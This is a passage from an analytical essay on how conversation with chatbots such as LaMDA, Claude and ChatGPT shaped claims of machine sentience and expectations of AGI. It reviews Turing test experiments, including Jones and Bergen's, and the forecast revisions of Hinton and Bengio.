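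He was aware of the objection and asked during the interview whether he might be "projecting or anthropomorphizing". He also asked LaMDA how it differed from ELIZA. The reply described ELIZA as a collection of keywords and LaMDA as using language with understanding. The description of ELIZA is fair, but a model could produce the whole answer from what people have written about chatbots.

When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and described itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. If he was right, LaMDA may have answered yes to him for the same reason, and neither answer is strong evidence about whether it was sentient.

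*Is LaMDA Mount Everest?*, an essay by Max Read, suggests that LaMDA was playing a role in the interview, "a sentient artificial intelligence", as readily as it had played Mount Everest. Its training text probably included many stories in which a computer describes becoming conscious, and few in which it says that it isn't conscious. Lemoine knew such stories too, so in Read's view the two were in effect writing science fiction together. The memo itself says that LaMDA generates characters which vary between conversations, and raises the question of whether to ask about the sentience of each one.

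Role-playing casts much more doubt on LaMDA's statements about its feelings than on evidence of its knowledge. LaMDA was only playing the role of Mount Everest when it gave Edmund Hillary's age at the time he reached the summit, but the age was correct.

### Sejnowski's reverse Turing test

In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski generalises the point about leading questions by comparing three interviews that led to very different conclusions. Agüera y Arcas talked to LaMDA and concluded that it could understand social concepts and keep track of what people believe about one another. Lemoine talked to the same family of models and concluded that it was sentient. Hofstadter asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, got nonsensical answers, and judged it clueless.

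Sejnowski suggests that each interviewer saw a reflection of himself. In a Turing test the judge tests the machine, but he thinks these conversations may have been tests of the interviewer, because a clever person's prompts will make the model look clever too. As evidence, he repeated Hofstadter's style of questioning but told GPT-3 to answer "Nonsense" to nonsense questions, and it largely did. He also proposed, but did not run, a test in which raters would score the intelligence of many interviewers and of the models they talked to. If he was right, the two sets of scores would correlate strongly.

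The hypothesis doesn't distinguish between mirroring an interviewer's expectations and mirroring his intelligence. The three interviews and the answer that Tiku got fit the first idea fairly well. But Hofstadter, a distinguished cognitive scientist, got the most foolish replies of the three, which doesn't fit the second. Sejnowski attributes this to naive prompting, but a clever person can write a bad prompt, so the replies would then reflect the prompt rather than the interviewer's intelligence. The comparison also involves only three interviews and two models, so some of the contrast may come from differences between GPT-3 and LaMDA.

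Even a strong correlation in the proposed test would have more than one explanation. A good interviewer also gets more out of a human candidate by asking questions that let the candidate show what he knows, but that doesn't mean the candidate has no knowledge of his own. In his paper, Sejnowski describes asking GPT-3 to summarise a technical abstract about synapses for a second-grade child. He considered the result better than anything he could have written himself, though it missed some subtleties. A mirror can't return more than it receives, so GPT-3 must have supplied something. Sejnowski would probably agree, since he rejects the view that LLMs merely parrot their training text.

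His hypothesis is therefore a good reason to distrust free conversation as a measure of a model's abilities, since it can make the model seem more or less capable than it is. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking every model the same questions, with answers they can check.

### What experts said, and whether AGI seemed nearer

Two days after the Post story, Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that researchers who agree on little else agreed that Lemoine was wrong. Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to the dog that hears a recording on a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Bender told Tiku that people had built machines that can "mindlessly generate words" but hadn't learned to stop imagining a mind behind them.

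Some critics went further and denied that such models were intelligent at all. Marcus wrote that neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 was "remotely intelligent". David Pfau, a researcher at DeepMind, predicted that the belief that language models were intelligent would one day seem as incredible as the fear that cameras would steal people's souls. The case against sentience doesn't show that the models lack intelligence, which would require evidence about what they can do. Pfau's prediction looks wrong so far, since *Nature* published an argument in 2026 that LLMs already have general intelligence.

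Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, called Lemoine's belief "a wake-up call" about how readily some people conflate creativity, intelligence and consciousness. The others mostly did not discuss the distinction between these.

Lemoine kept intelligence and sentience apart to some extent. In his memo, he called LaMDA "possibly the most intelligent man-made artifact ever created" and then asked, as a further question, whether it was sentient. He told Tiku that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. In these statements, he did not claim that LaMDA was AGI or predict when AGI would arrive.

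Lemoine overrated what LaMDA could do. He called it the best research assistant he had ever had, with "good ideas" about proving that P = NP, a problem in computer science, and about uniting quantum theory with general relativity. Both problems are unsolved, so he had no easy way to tell a good idea from one that only sounded good. When Tiku asked for bold ideas on climate change, LaMDA suggested public transport, less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags. Lemoine's praise for LaMDA's research is a better example of the ELIZA effect in Hofstadter's sense than his belief in its feelings, because others could test its research ability.

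It is hard to say whether the episode made AGI seem nearer, because nobody appears to have asked people for forecasts before and after it, and few people outside Google could try LaMDA. Some influential people did connect conversation with larger hopes for AI. Agüera y Arcas, who had rejected Lemoine's claim, wrote in *The Economist* two days before the Post story that he had felt the ground shift under his feet and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had often said that large language models might be the path to AGI, and that February he had tweeted that they may be "slightly conscious".

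The reaction in June probably made such remarks more embarrassing. Gabriel, answering for Google, grouped sentience with AGI. He said that some people were considering "sentient or general AI" as a long-term possibility, but that it made no sense to do so by anthropomorphizing present models. Bender treated Lemoine's mistake as a product of AGI talk, and mocked Brundage for supposing that a company building ever-larger models in pursuit of AGI had no influence on what people believed about chatbots. A researcher who thought that LLMs were on the way to AGI now risked sounding like Lemoine, even if their reasons had nothing to do with feelings. But this is an inference from a few days of public comment, which is weak evidence of what researchers privately expected. Any effect on the general public had only about five months to develop before ChatGPT was released and people could judge a chatbot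 for themselves.

### Richard Dawkins and Claude

By 2026 anybody could talk to a far more capable model, and the best-known person to declare one conscious was Dawkins, a professional sceptic. On 2 May, in *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) took the Turing test as his standard. In his version, the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine survives, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious. Claude had written him a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a task Turing had suggested, then versions in Gaelic and in the styles of Burns, Keats and others. Dawkins accused people who had accepted the test while it was hypothetical of changing their standard, and asked what more it could take to convince them.

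Richard Dawkins was most impressed by Claude's comments on the text of his unpublished novel. ThePrint's *Biologist Richard Dawkins experiments with Anthropic’s Claude, says AI can be conscious* (2026) quotes his reaction, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He named this Claude "Claudia", started a second conversation with "Claudius", and passed letters between them. Rationale Magazine's *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* (2026) points out that he did not claim to be certain.

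His other argument came from evolution. Gizmodo's *The Father of Memetics Has Become a Meme About AI Psychosis* quotes him asking, if these creatures are not conscious, "then what the hell is consciousness for?" The idea is that natural selection probably wouldn't have produced consciousness unless it helped animals do something, so if a machine can do the same things without it, its benefit is hard to explain. But consciousness could be the way evolution happened to produce certain abilities without being the only way to produce them. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and we don't conclude that flapping is useless to birds or that aeroplanes must secretly flap. Consciousness might also be useful for something that Claude doesn't do, such as keeping a body alive.

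Many of the replies used Dawkins's own work against him. He had spent decades telling creationists that being unable to imagine how the eye evolved is not an argument, and one Reddit user quoted by ThePrint objected that he was now making the same mistake about a machine. Marcus named the affair "the Claude Delusion", as Ingram recounts in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?* Seth called the chatbot "just all talk". *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) called the essay thoughtful but criticized Dawkins for showing no sign of having consulted an expert. In *AI and the False Consciousness Trap*, Varoufakis (2026) considered the conclusion "a bridge too far" but also a statement of great significance. Dawkins had some defenders, including one who accused the critics of dismissing the question in bad faith because they feared what it might mean for human beings.

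Lemoine relied heavily on LaMDA's statements that it was sentient, whereas Claude made no such statement to Dawkins. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, the answer began "I genuinely don't know with any certainty what my inner life is", but he did not accept it. This counts against a simple form of Sejnowski's hypothesis, since Claude's answer did not reflect what Dawkins believed. The answer isn't good evidence about consciousness, because a developer can train a model to sound uncertain or sure about itself. Mirroring may still have affected the tone, since Dawkins is a literary man with philosophical interests and the letters between Claudia and Claudius were literary and philosophical.

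Dawkins also had better evidence of the chatbot's ability than Lemoine did. He knew his own novel, so he could tell whether Claude's comments on it were accurate, although an author may be too ready to find understanding in a reader who admires his book. One could accept that Claude had read the novel well and still doubt that it felt anything. Dawkins seems to have inferred a mind from the ability, whereas sceptics usually worry that people see a mind first and then overrate the ability.

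Dawkins came close to a claim about AGI in one sentence. The blogger Kottke quotes him as convinced that these systems are "at least as competent as any evolved organism". Taken literally, this means that AI had already equalled people at everything they do, since humans are evolved organisms. Sonnets, jokes and literary criticism are impressive evidence of skill with language, but they can't show that a system could manage a long project or find its way across a room. Dawkins may have meant the remark loosely, in an essay mainly about consciousness.

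## The Turing test as a yardstick for machine intelligence

Richard Dawkins took his standard for consciousness from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. But Turing proposed his test to replace a different question, whether machines can think. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question.

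### Why Turing chose conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because answering it by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think" would turn it into an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type replies to an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and, as *Who are you?* (2026) explains, asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine each try to convince a judge that they are the human.

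Conversation appealed to Turing because he thought questions and answers suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes him. A chess program can beat every human being without being able to play draughts, but in conversation a judge can test for this kind of narrowness by changing the subject. Turing's sample questions cover a sonnet, an addition and a chess problem. His imaginary witness takes about thirty seconds over the addition and gets it wrong, presumably because a quick, correct answer would look like a machine's.

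The judge can also question the player in depth on one subject. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet about a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author answers that it wouldn't scan.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Many people have since treated this forecast as the pass mark, so that a program passes if it fools 30% of judges, but Turing did not make it part of the test. He was much more cautious about a harder version with no questions barred. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, which Copeland (2004) lists in *The Essential Turing* among Turing's later accounts of the test, Turing guessed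 that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance.

### Programs that won by evasion

The usual objection to a short Turing test is that it measures the judge's credulity. If people readily see a mind in a program's words, a program could pass without having much of a mind. Early programs provided plenty of evidence for this objection.

Programmers often disguised a program's odd replies by having it imitate someone who might plausibly give them. In 1972 the psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby presented PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient, so ignoring a question or turning hostile fitted the diagnosis. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, each program had to keep to one topic. The winner's programmer chose "whimsical conversation", in which an irrelevant reply can pass for a joke, and half of the ten judges took his program for a person.

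Eugene Goostman became the most famous of these programs in June 2014, when the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that it had passed the Turing test. Its persona was a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its English. When it had no good answer, it joked or asked a question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, and it replied between two and four, maybe three. A third of the contest's judges took Goostman for a human after five minutes. That counts as a pass only if Turing's prediction is treated as the pass mark.

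Defenders of the test reply that a long interrogation by experts would expose such tricks. A judge may forgive one strange answer, but Weizenbaum had noticed that users abandon their picture of a conversation partner once they have to make too many excuses for it. A program couldn't rely on prepared replies for long either. If a judge could make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be a million possible sequences after two turns and 10^30 after ten.

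In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, because a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation would pass the Turing test without thinking. He may be right in principle, but nobody could build such a machine, so a real program that passed after two hours of hard questions would have to produce its answers in some other way.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

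The most careful Turing tests of LLMs come from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego. (Neither is among the four San Diego academics who claimed in *Nature* that AGI has arrived.) They included ELIZA in each experiment. If judges can spot ELIZA but not an LLM, the LLM's success can't be explained by careless judging alone.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner, who may be a person or a program. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to say which is the person. The table gives the share of games in which judges decided each program was human. The figures for LLMs are for the best prompt (the instructions that tell a model how to behave).

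| Partner | Two-party, 2023 | Two-party, 2024 | Three-party, 5 minutes | Three-party, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 27% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 50% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 54% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | – | – | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 59% |
| Real people | 63% | 67% | – | – |

Jones and Bergen recruited volunteers through social media to play on a public website for the first experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023). GPT-4 fooled judges in 41% of games with its best prompt but only 6% with its worst. ELIZA fooled judges nearly twice as often as GPT-3.5 did with its best prompt, although GPT-3.5 could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could not.

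Jones and Bergen suggest several reasons why ELIZA fooled some judges. It was neither wordy nor eager to help, so it didn't behave as judges expected a modern chatbot to. It also said very little of substance, so it made no obvious factual mistakes. And some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. The detailed results fit this last reason. ELIZA fooled at most one in six judges who were playing for the first time, which implies that it succeeded in about four in ten of its later games. Players who had already talked to the LLMs may have been looking for something more polished, though there were only 28 of these later games. A judge who reasons in this way attributes ELIZA's poor replies to a person rather than reading understanding into them.

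GPT-3.5's low score was probably due in large part to its prompts, and each prompt shown in the results was used in only 21 games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled version with 500 paid participants, who each played one five-minute game. This time they gave both models a prompt adapted from the best one in the earlier work. It told the model to be a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes, didn't take the game very seriously and didn't know too much, especially about languages and mathematics.

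With this prompt, GPT-3.5's score rose to 50%, and GPT-4 scored only slightly higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 was clearly better at exams and reasoning problems. A test that barely separates the two models is a poor measure of progress towards AGI, at least in this short form.

A judge in a two-party test can also be too trusting or too suspicious with everyone. The three-party test largely removes this problem, because a judge who picks the program has to reject a real person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 five-minute games played by students and paid online participants. Half of the games had eight messages or fewer. The persona was again a young person who used slang, this time an introvert who knew a lot about internet culture. The 73% figure became widely known in 2025 from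 an early version of the paper.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, even though its prompt stated that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. GPT-4o, also without a persona, won 21%, about the same as ELIZA. The persona gave GPT-4.5 no new abilities, so its win rate must have risen from 36% to 73% because of how it presented itself.

Jones and Bergen deny that simple tricks explain the result. They reasonably argue that a program has to seem more human than a real person to win a three-party game, and that a few spelling mistakes won't achieve that. However, GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old, while the human players had no such instructions. The researchers themselves wonder whether people would have drawn level if they had played the same role. The score of 73% is also odd, since judges should choose a perfect imitation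 of a person only about 50% of the time. The researchers explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a person, and that GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than most people did.

### The cues that judges used

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the five-minute three-party games, judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation, such as a partner who kept avoiding questions. Some could cite only a feeling.

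Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Questions about human experience were among the least useful. The researchers suggest that models find these easy to answer because their training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their faces. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked such questions had been fairly accurate, so a question that helps identify one model may not work on the next.

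Judges were especially accurate when they chose a partner as the human because it didn't know something. Some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The judges were trying to identify a human, and a very intelligent partner would not necessarily have seemed like one. A system with general intelligence could therefore fail by answering too well, while GPT-4.5 passed partly by hiding what it knew. Its result is good evidence that it could keep up a character in casual conversation, but some people have cited it as evidence for the much stronger claim that AGI already exists.

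### Longer tests and better judges

The fifteen-minute experiment was a first step towards the harder test that defenders have in mind. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before and still did no better than guessing against either GPT-5 or Llama. The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Llama won 56% of its fifteen-minute games, compared with 65% of its five-minute games against judges from the same recruitment site, but a gap of this size could be chance.

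*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, tried an unfamiliar setting instead of a longer test. The researchers expected Finnish language and culture to give the model away. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. With so few games, the judges' real success rate could be well above or below half. Speech seems to be harder for machines than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and human judges were right about 73% of the time.

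Expert judges might do better, but there is little evidence of it yet. People who said they knew more about LLMs, or used chatbots more often, did not judge more accurately in either the 2024 experiment or the three-party ones. This is weak evidence about real experts, who might know which questions current models still get wrong. Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts, and tests lasting an hour or more, to future research. The claim that LLMs have passed the Turing test is therefore well supported for short conversations with ordinary judges, but these experiments don't show whether a model would pass after hours of expert questioning.

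### Turing tests in AGI forecasts

Conversation also matters to AGI timelines because several well-known forecasting questions about AGI include a Turing test among their conditions. Such questions need conditions that somebody can check.

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Writings by Ray Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules, quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, require at least three trials. In each trial, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so the computer faces six hours of questions. It must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

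In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor took the test to require a computer to communicate in text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil also took the test seriously enough to reject an easy win. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when Goostman's supporters announced their success, he posted a transcript to show how poor the conversation was. He expected a long period of dubious claims. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have given an AI an 85% chance of passing the bet's test in time.

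Two other Metaculus questions are the ones that people usually quote as AGI forecasts. The first asks when a "weakly general AI" will exist. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was meant for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in text, and which nobody ever won;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
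- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus's administrators interpret the first condition as a test with well-informed judges who are trying to identify the machine, which rules out a result like Goostman's. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called that condition the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. The word "weakly" was added to the question's title later. The Metaculus page *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows the earlier title, which simply said AGI.

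The second question, about the "first general AI system", is more demanding. Longterm Wiki reproduces its conversation clause, which requires a system to pass a two-hour test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The judges must ask "interesting and difficult questions" and try to identify the computer. One well-designed demonstration is enough. The same system must also assemble a complicated model car, answer expert questions across many fields and write computer programs.

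Neither question can resolve until a system meets every condition. If T is the date of resolution and T₁ to T₄ are the dates at which AI first meets each of the four conditions, then

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 expects AI to pass the Turing test in 2045 and to meet the other three conditions for weakly general AI by 2027. After trying a fluent chatbot, she brings the first date forward to 2030. Her forecast for the whole question can then move from 2045 to 2030, even though her views on the other conditions haven't changed. On the harder question, if she doesn't expect a robot to assemble the model car until 2035, the same change can bring her forecast forward only to 2035. The Turing test is the only condition in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, so the whole forecast depends on it.

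The question's criteria include conversation, so better conversation is a good reason to expect an earlier resolution, and she need not have fallen for the ELIZA effect to change her date. But it would be a mistake to quote her new date as a forecast of when machines will be able to run a company or do scientific research, since she may not have changed her mind about those.

The strength of this objection depends on how well the long test works. If two hours of difficult questions can probe almost every field, as Turing hoped, a program that passed would need many of the abilities people associate with AGI. In that case, a forecaster should pay much more attention to how chatbots handle hard questions than to how natural they sound in five minutes of small talk.

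Requiring a system to pass a Turing test can also delay the resolution of a forecasting question about AGI. Developers usually train their chatbots to admit that they are machines, and a company has little commercial reason to build one that can pass as human for two hours. Somebody also has to organise the test. The question could therefore stay open even after a system could do most of what people want from AGI, because nobody had trained it to imitate human mistakes.

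## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed expectations of AGI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following summer several leading researchers had said publicly that they expected AGI much sooner than before. The release works as a rough natural experiment because developers could already pay to use closely related models. Most of what changed that day was the chat format, the fine-tuning for dialogue and the free access. If these changes alone made people expect AGI sooner, the sceptics would have a good case that people were responding more to the models' conversation than to their ability.

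### What was new about ChatGPT

| Date | Release | Users |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | A limited group of developers |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 without a waiting list | Anyone in a supported country who signed up |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with fine-tuning to follow instructions | Developers |
| March 2022 | The first of the models that OpenAI later named GPT-3.5 | Developers |
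| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model with further fine-tuning for dialogue | Anyone, free of charge |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers and some developers |

OpenAI's own staff did not think they were releasing a breakthrough. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the company had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in the same interviews that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that developers had been able to use much the same models for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, told Patel (2024) in a podcast interview that the company already had models that followed instructions. The public reacted very differently. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's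 where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023.

A sudden leap in ability can't explain the excitement of December 2022, because the models had improved earlier and few people had noticed. Fluency may not explain it either, because most of those 100 million people had never used a language model before. Someone who had only read about GPT-3 could now try ChatGPT on her own homework, and what it could do may have impressed her as much as how well it talked.

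The fine-tuning also made the model more useful. When OpenAI tested InstructGPT, raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger network had presumably learned more from its training text, but it was worse at doing what people asked. Fine-tuning for dialogue also helped, because a user who could point out a mistake or ask for a simpler explanation got more from the model than a single answer would provide.

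The reaction to ChatGPT was a reason to expect faster progress. MIT Technology Review reported a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, which was building the technology into Office and Bing. Money on this scale pays for computing power and researchers, so an investor could reasonably have expected AGI sooner without ever using the chatbot.

GPT-4 appeared in the same chat window as GPT-3.5, which was already fluent, but it could do considerably more. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 70th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT and GPT-4 at about the 89th. People who changed their forecasts because of GPT-4 had a better reason than good conversation, though they may have overestimated the pace of progress. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released three and a half months apart, but the gap in training was roughly twice as long. OpenAI finished training ChatGPT's underlying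 model in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Bengio (2023) said that all three had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence, although LeCun remained a prominent critic of the idea that language models would reach that level. Forecasts in the wider field also moved closer. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023.

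Hinton and Bengio each gave several reasons in 2023, and only some of them concerned language.

| Reason | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Command of language | Google's PaLM could explain jokes | The best systems were "essentially passing the Turing test" |
| Breadth of knowledge | GPT-4 knew far more than any one person | Not one of his stated reasons for an earlier date |
| Reasoning | GPT-4 could already do "simple reasoning" | GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning |
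| Speed of progress | He expected reasoning to improve quickly | Systems like ChatGPT came 10 to 20 years early |
| How digital systems learn | Copies of a model can share what each one learns | Computers exchange knowledge far faster than people |

Hinton had shortened his timeline before GPT-4 came out. In a CBS interview on 1 March 2023 (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023), he said that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might be "20 years or less" (University of Toronto, *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*). Two months later, *‘We’ve discovered the secret of immortality’* (Hern, 2023) reported that his estimate had fallen from 30–50 years to 5–20. The two new estimates hardly differ, so GPT-4's public release probably did little to change his view. He also told Hern that he wouldn't rule out one or two years, or 100.

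Hinton's surprise about language came from an earlier model, PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and Hinton says in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that this "shocked me". In a later interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says he had always treated explaining a joke as a criterion of real understanding, because a person has to understand quite a lot to see why a joke is funny. If he remembers this correctly, he chose the test before a machine passed it, which makes it much better evidence than a test chosen afterwards.

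It is unclear how good a test this was. Google said that PaLM could explain new jokes that were not on the web, which makes memorised explanations unlikely, but the company chose which examples to publish. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found that ChatGPT explained real jokes well but also made up plausible explanations for jokes that didn't work. A tester who tried only good jokes would have missed this. Hinton may have been right that PaLM understood a good deal, but a convincing explanation could also mislead a reader in the way Hofstadter described.

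Hinton's other main reason, which has little to do with how a chatbot sounds, is that the models might be better than the brain. He told Hern that he came to this view when he tried to work out how the brain could run the learning algorithm behind them and decided that perhaps it couldn't. Their advantage is that a developer can run many copies of the same network. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said this was the idea that made him nervous at the beginning of 2023.

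Copies of a model share what they learn during training. Each copy works through different text and calculates small changes to the connections in the network, and the computers combine these changes so that every copy stays identical. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, compares this with speech, which conveys about 39 bits of information a second. PaLM had 540 billion parameters. If each takes up 16 bits, a link carrying 100 billion bits a second could copy the whole network in about a minute and a half, while speech would take about 7,000 years. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since people don't teach by dictating the state of their brains, and a short sentence can convey a great deal to somebody who already knows the subject. The advantage was also limited to training, because the chatbots of 2023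 did not share what one user told them with every other copy.

Computers could already share knowledge like this in 2015, when Hinton still thought brains were better. He later learned how much a network could do with this kind of learning. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports his claim that the models know a thousand times as much as a person, even though they have far fewer connections. This suggested to Hinton that their learning algorithm stores knowledge more efficiently. But PaLM learned from 780 billion tokens, whereas a child learns to speak fluently from well under a billion words, so people learn far more from each example. His comparison also depends on GPT-4 really having the knowledge, which users could check by asking it factual questions.

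Hinton did not think the chatbots of 2023 were AGI. "Right now, they're not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell," he told the BBC, in an interview that Taylor reports. He thought their fluency made people underestimate what had happened, and told The Spectator that it was as if aliens had landed and nobody had quite noticed "because they speak very good English".

TIME describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", but he writes that he first looked for its failures. He found some incoherent answers and concluded that it was still far from system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed, mainly because the best systems had mastered language to a degree he found "completely unexpected". He said only that ChatGPT could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning", but he thought the progress in reasoning was apparent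 with GPT-4.

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio described the systems that worried him as ones that pass the test, and explained that he had signed an open letter calling for a pause because of an "unexpected acceleration". The claim about the test was premature, because GPT-4 still did clearly worse than people in Jones and Bergen's first experiment that year.

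Bengio shortened his forecast for human-level AI by more than the conversational ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 alone would justify. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that most AI researchers had expected something like these systems in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. Those rough figures put human-level AI 30 to 40 years after a system like GPT-4, so if he had learned only that such a system already existed, he should still have expected to wait that long. Instead he went from "decades to centuries" to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence, so he must also have decided that the remaining problems were easier than he had thought.

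He gives two reasons for this in his essay. First, GPT-4's reasoning had improved although its basic design had probably not changed, which suggested that more computing power and better data might achieve much of what he had thought would require new ideas. Second, he had been working for over two years on a way of training large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. Other people could test the first reason with later models, but the second depended on his confidence in his own unfinished research, which outsiders could not easily judge.

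Both men explained their change of mind to journalists and the public after the event, so their accounts are not controlled records of what caused it. They were also warning about the dangers of AI, and their reasons for thinking AI dangerous overlap with their reasons for thinking it near. Others changed their minds too, including Hofstadter, whose reversal is striking because he had defined the ELIZA effect. These reversals do not prove that the new forecasts were right, but the forecasts are hard to attribute to a chatbot's charm alone.

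### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the best-known attempt to argue that the model went beyond fluency. OpenAI had given them an early version of GPT-4 during its development. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, though incomplete, version of AGI.

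"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft Research paper on GPT-4, used a definition of intelligence signed by 52 psychologists in 1994. The definition covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. The researchers were wary of standard benchmarks because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, which might have included the answers. So they invented unusual tasks and asked follow-up questions.

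In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with typed commands. The version they used accepted only text, so it had never processed a picture, but it produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. The researchers then altered the drawing code, removed the part for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 added the horn in the right place on the head. To do this, it had to work out which shapes formed the head from a list of shapes and coordinates, which takes more than the ability to write fluently about unicorns.

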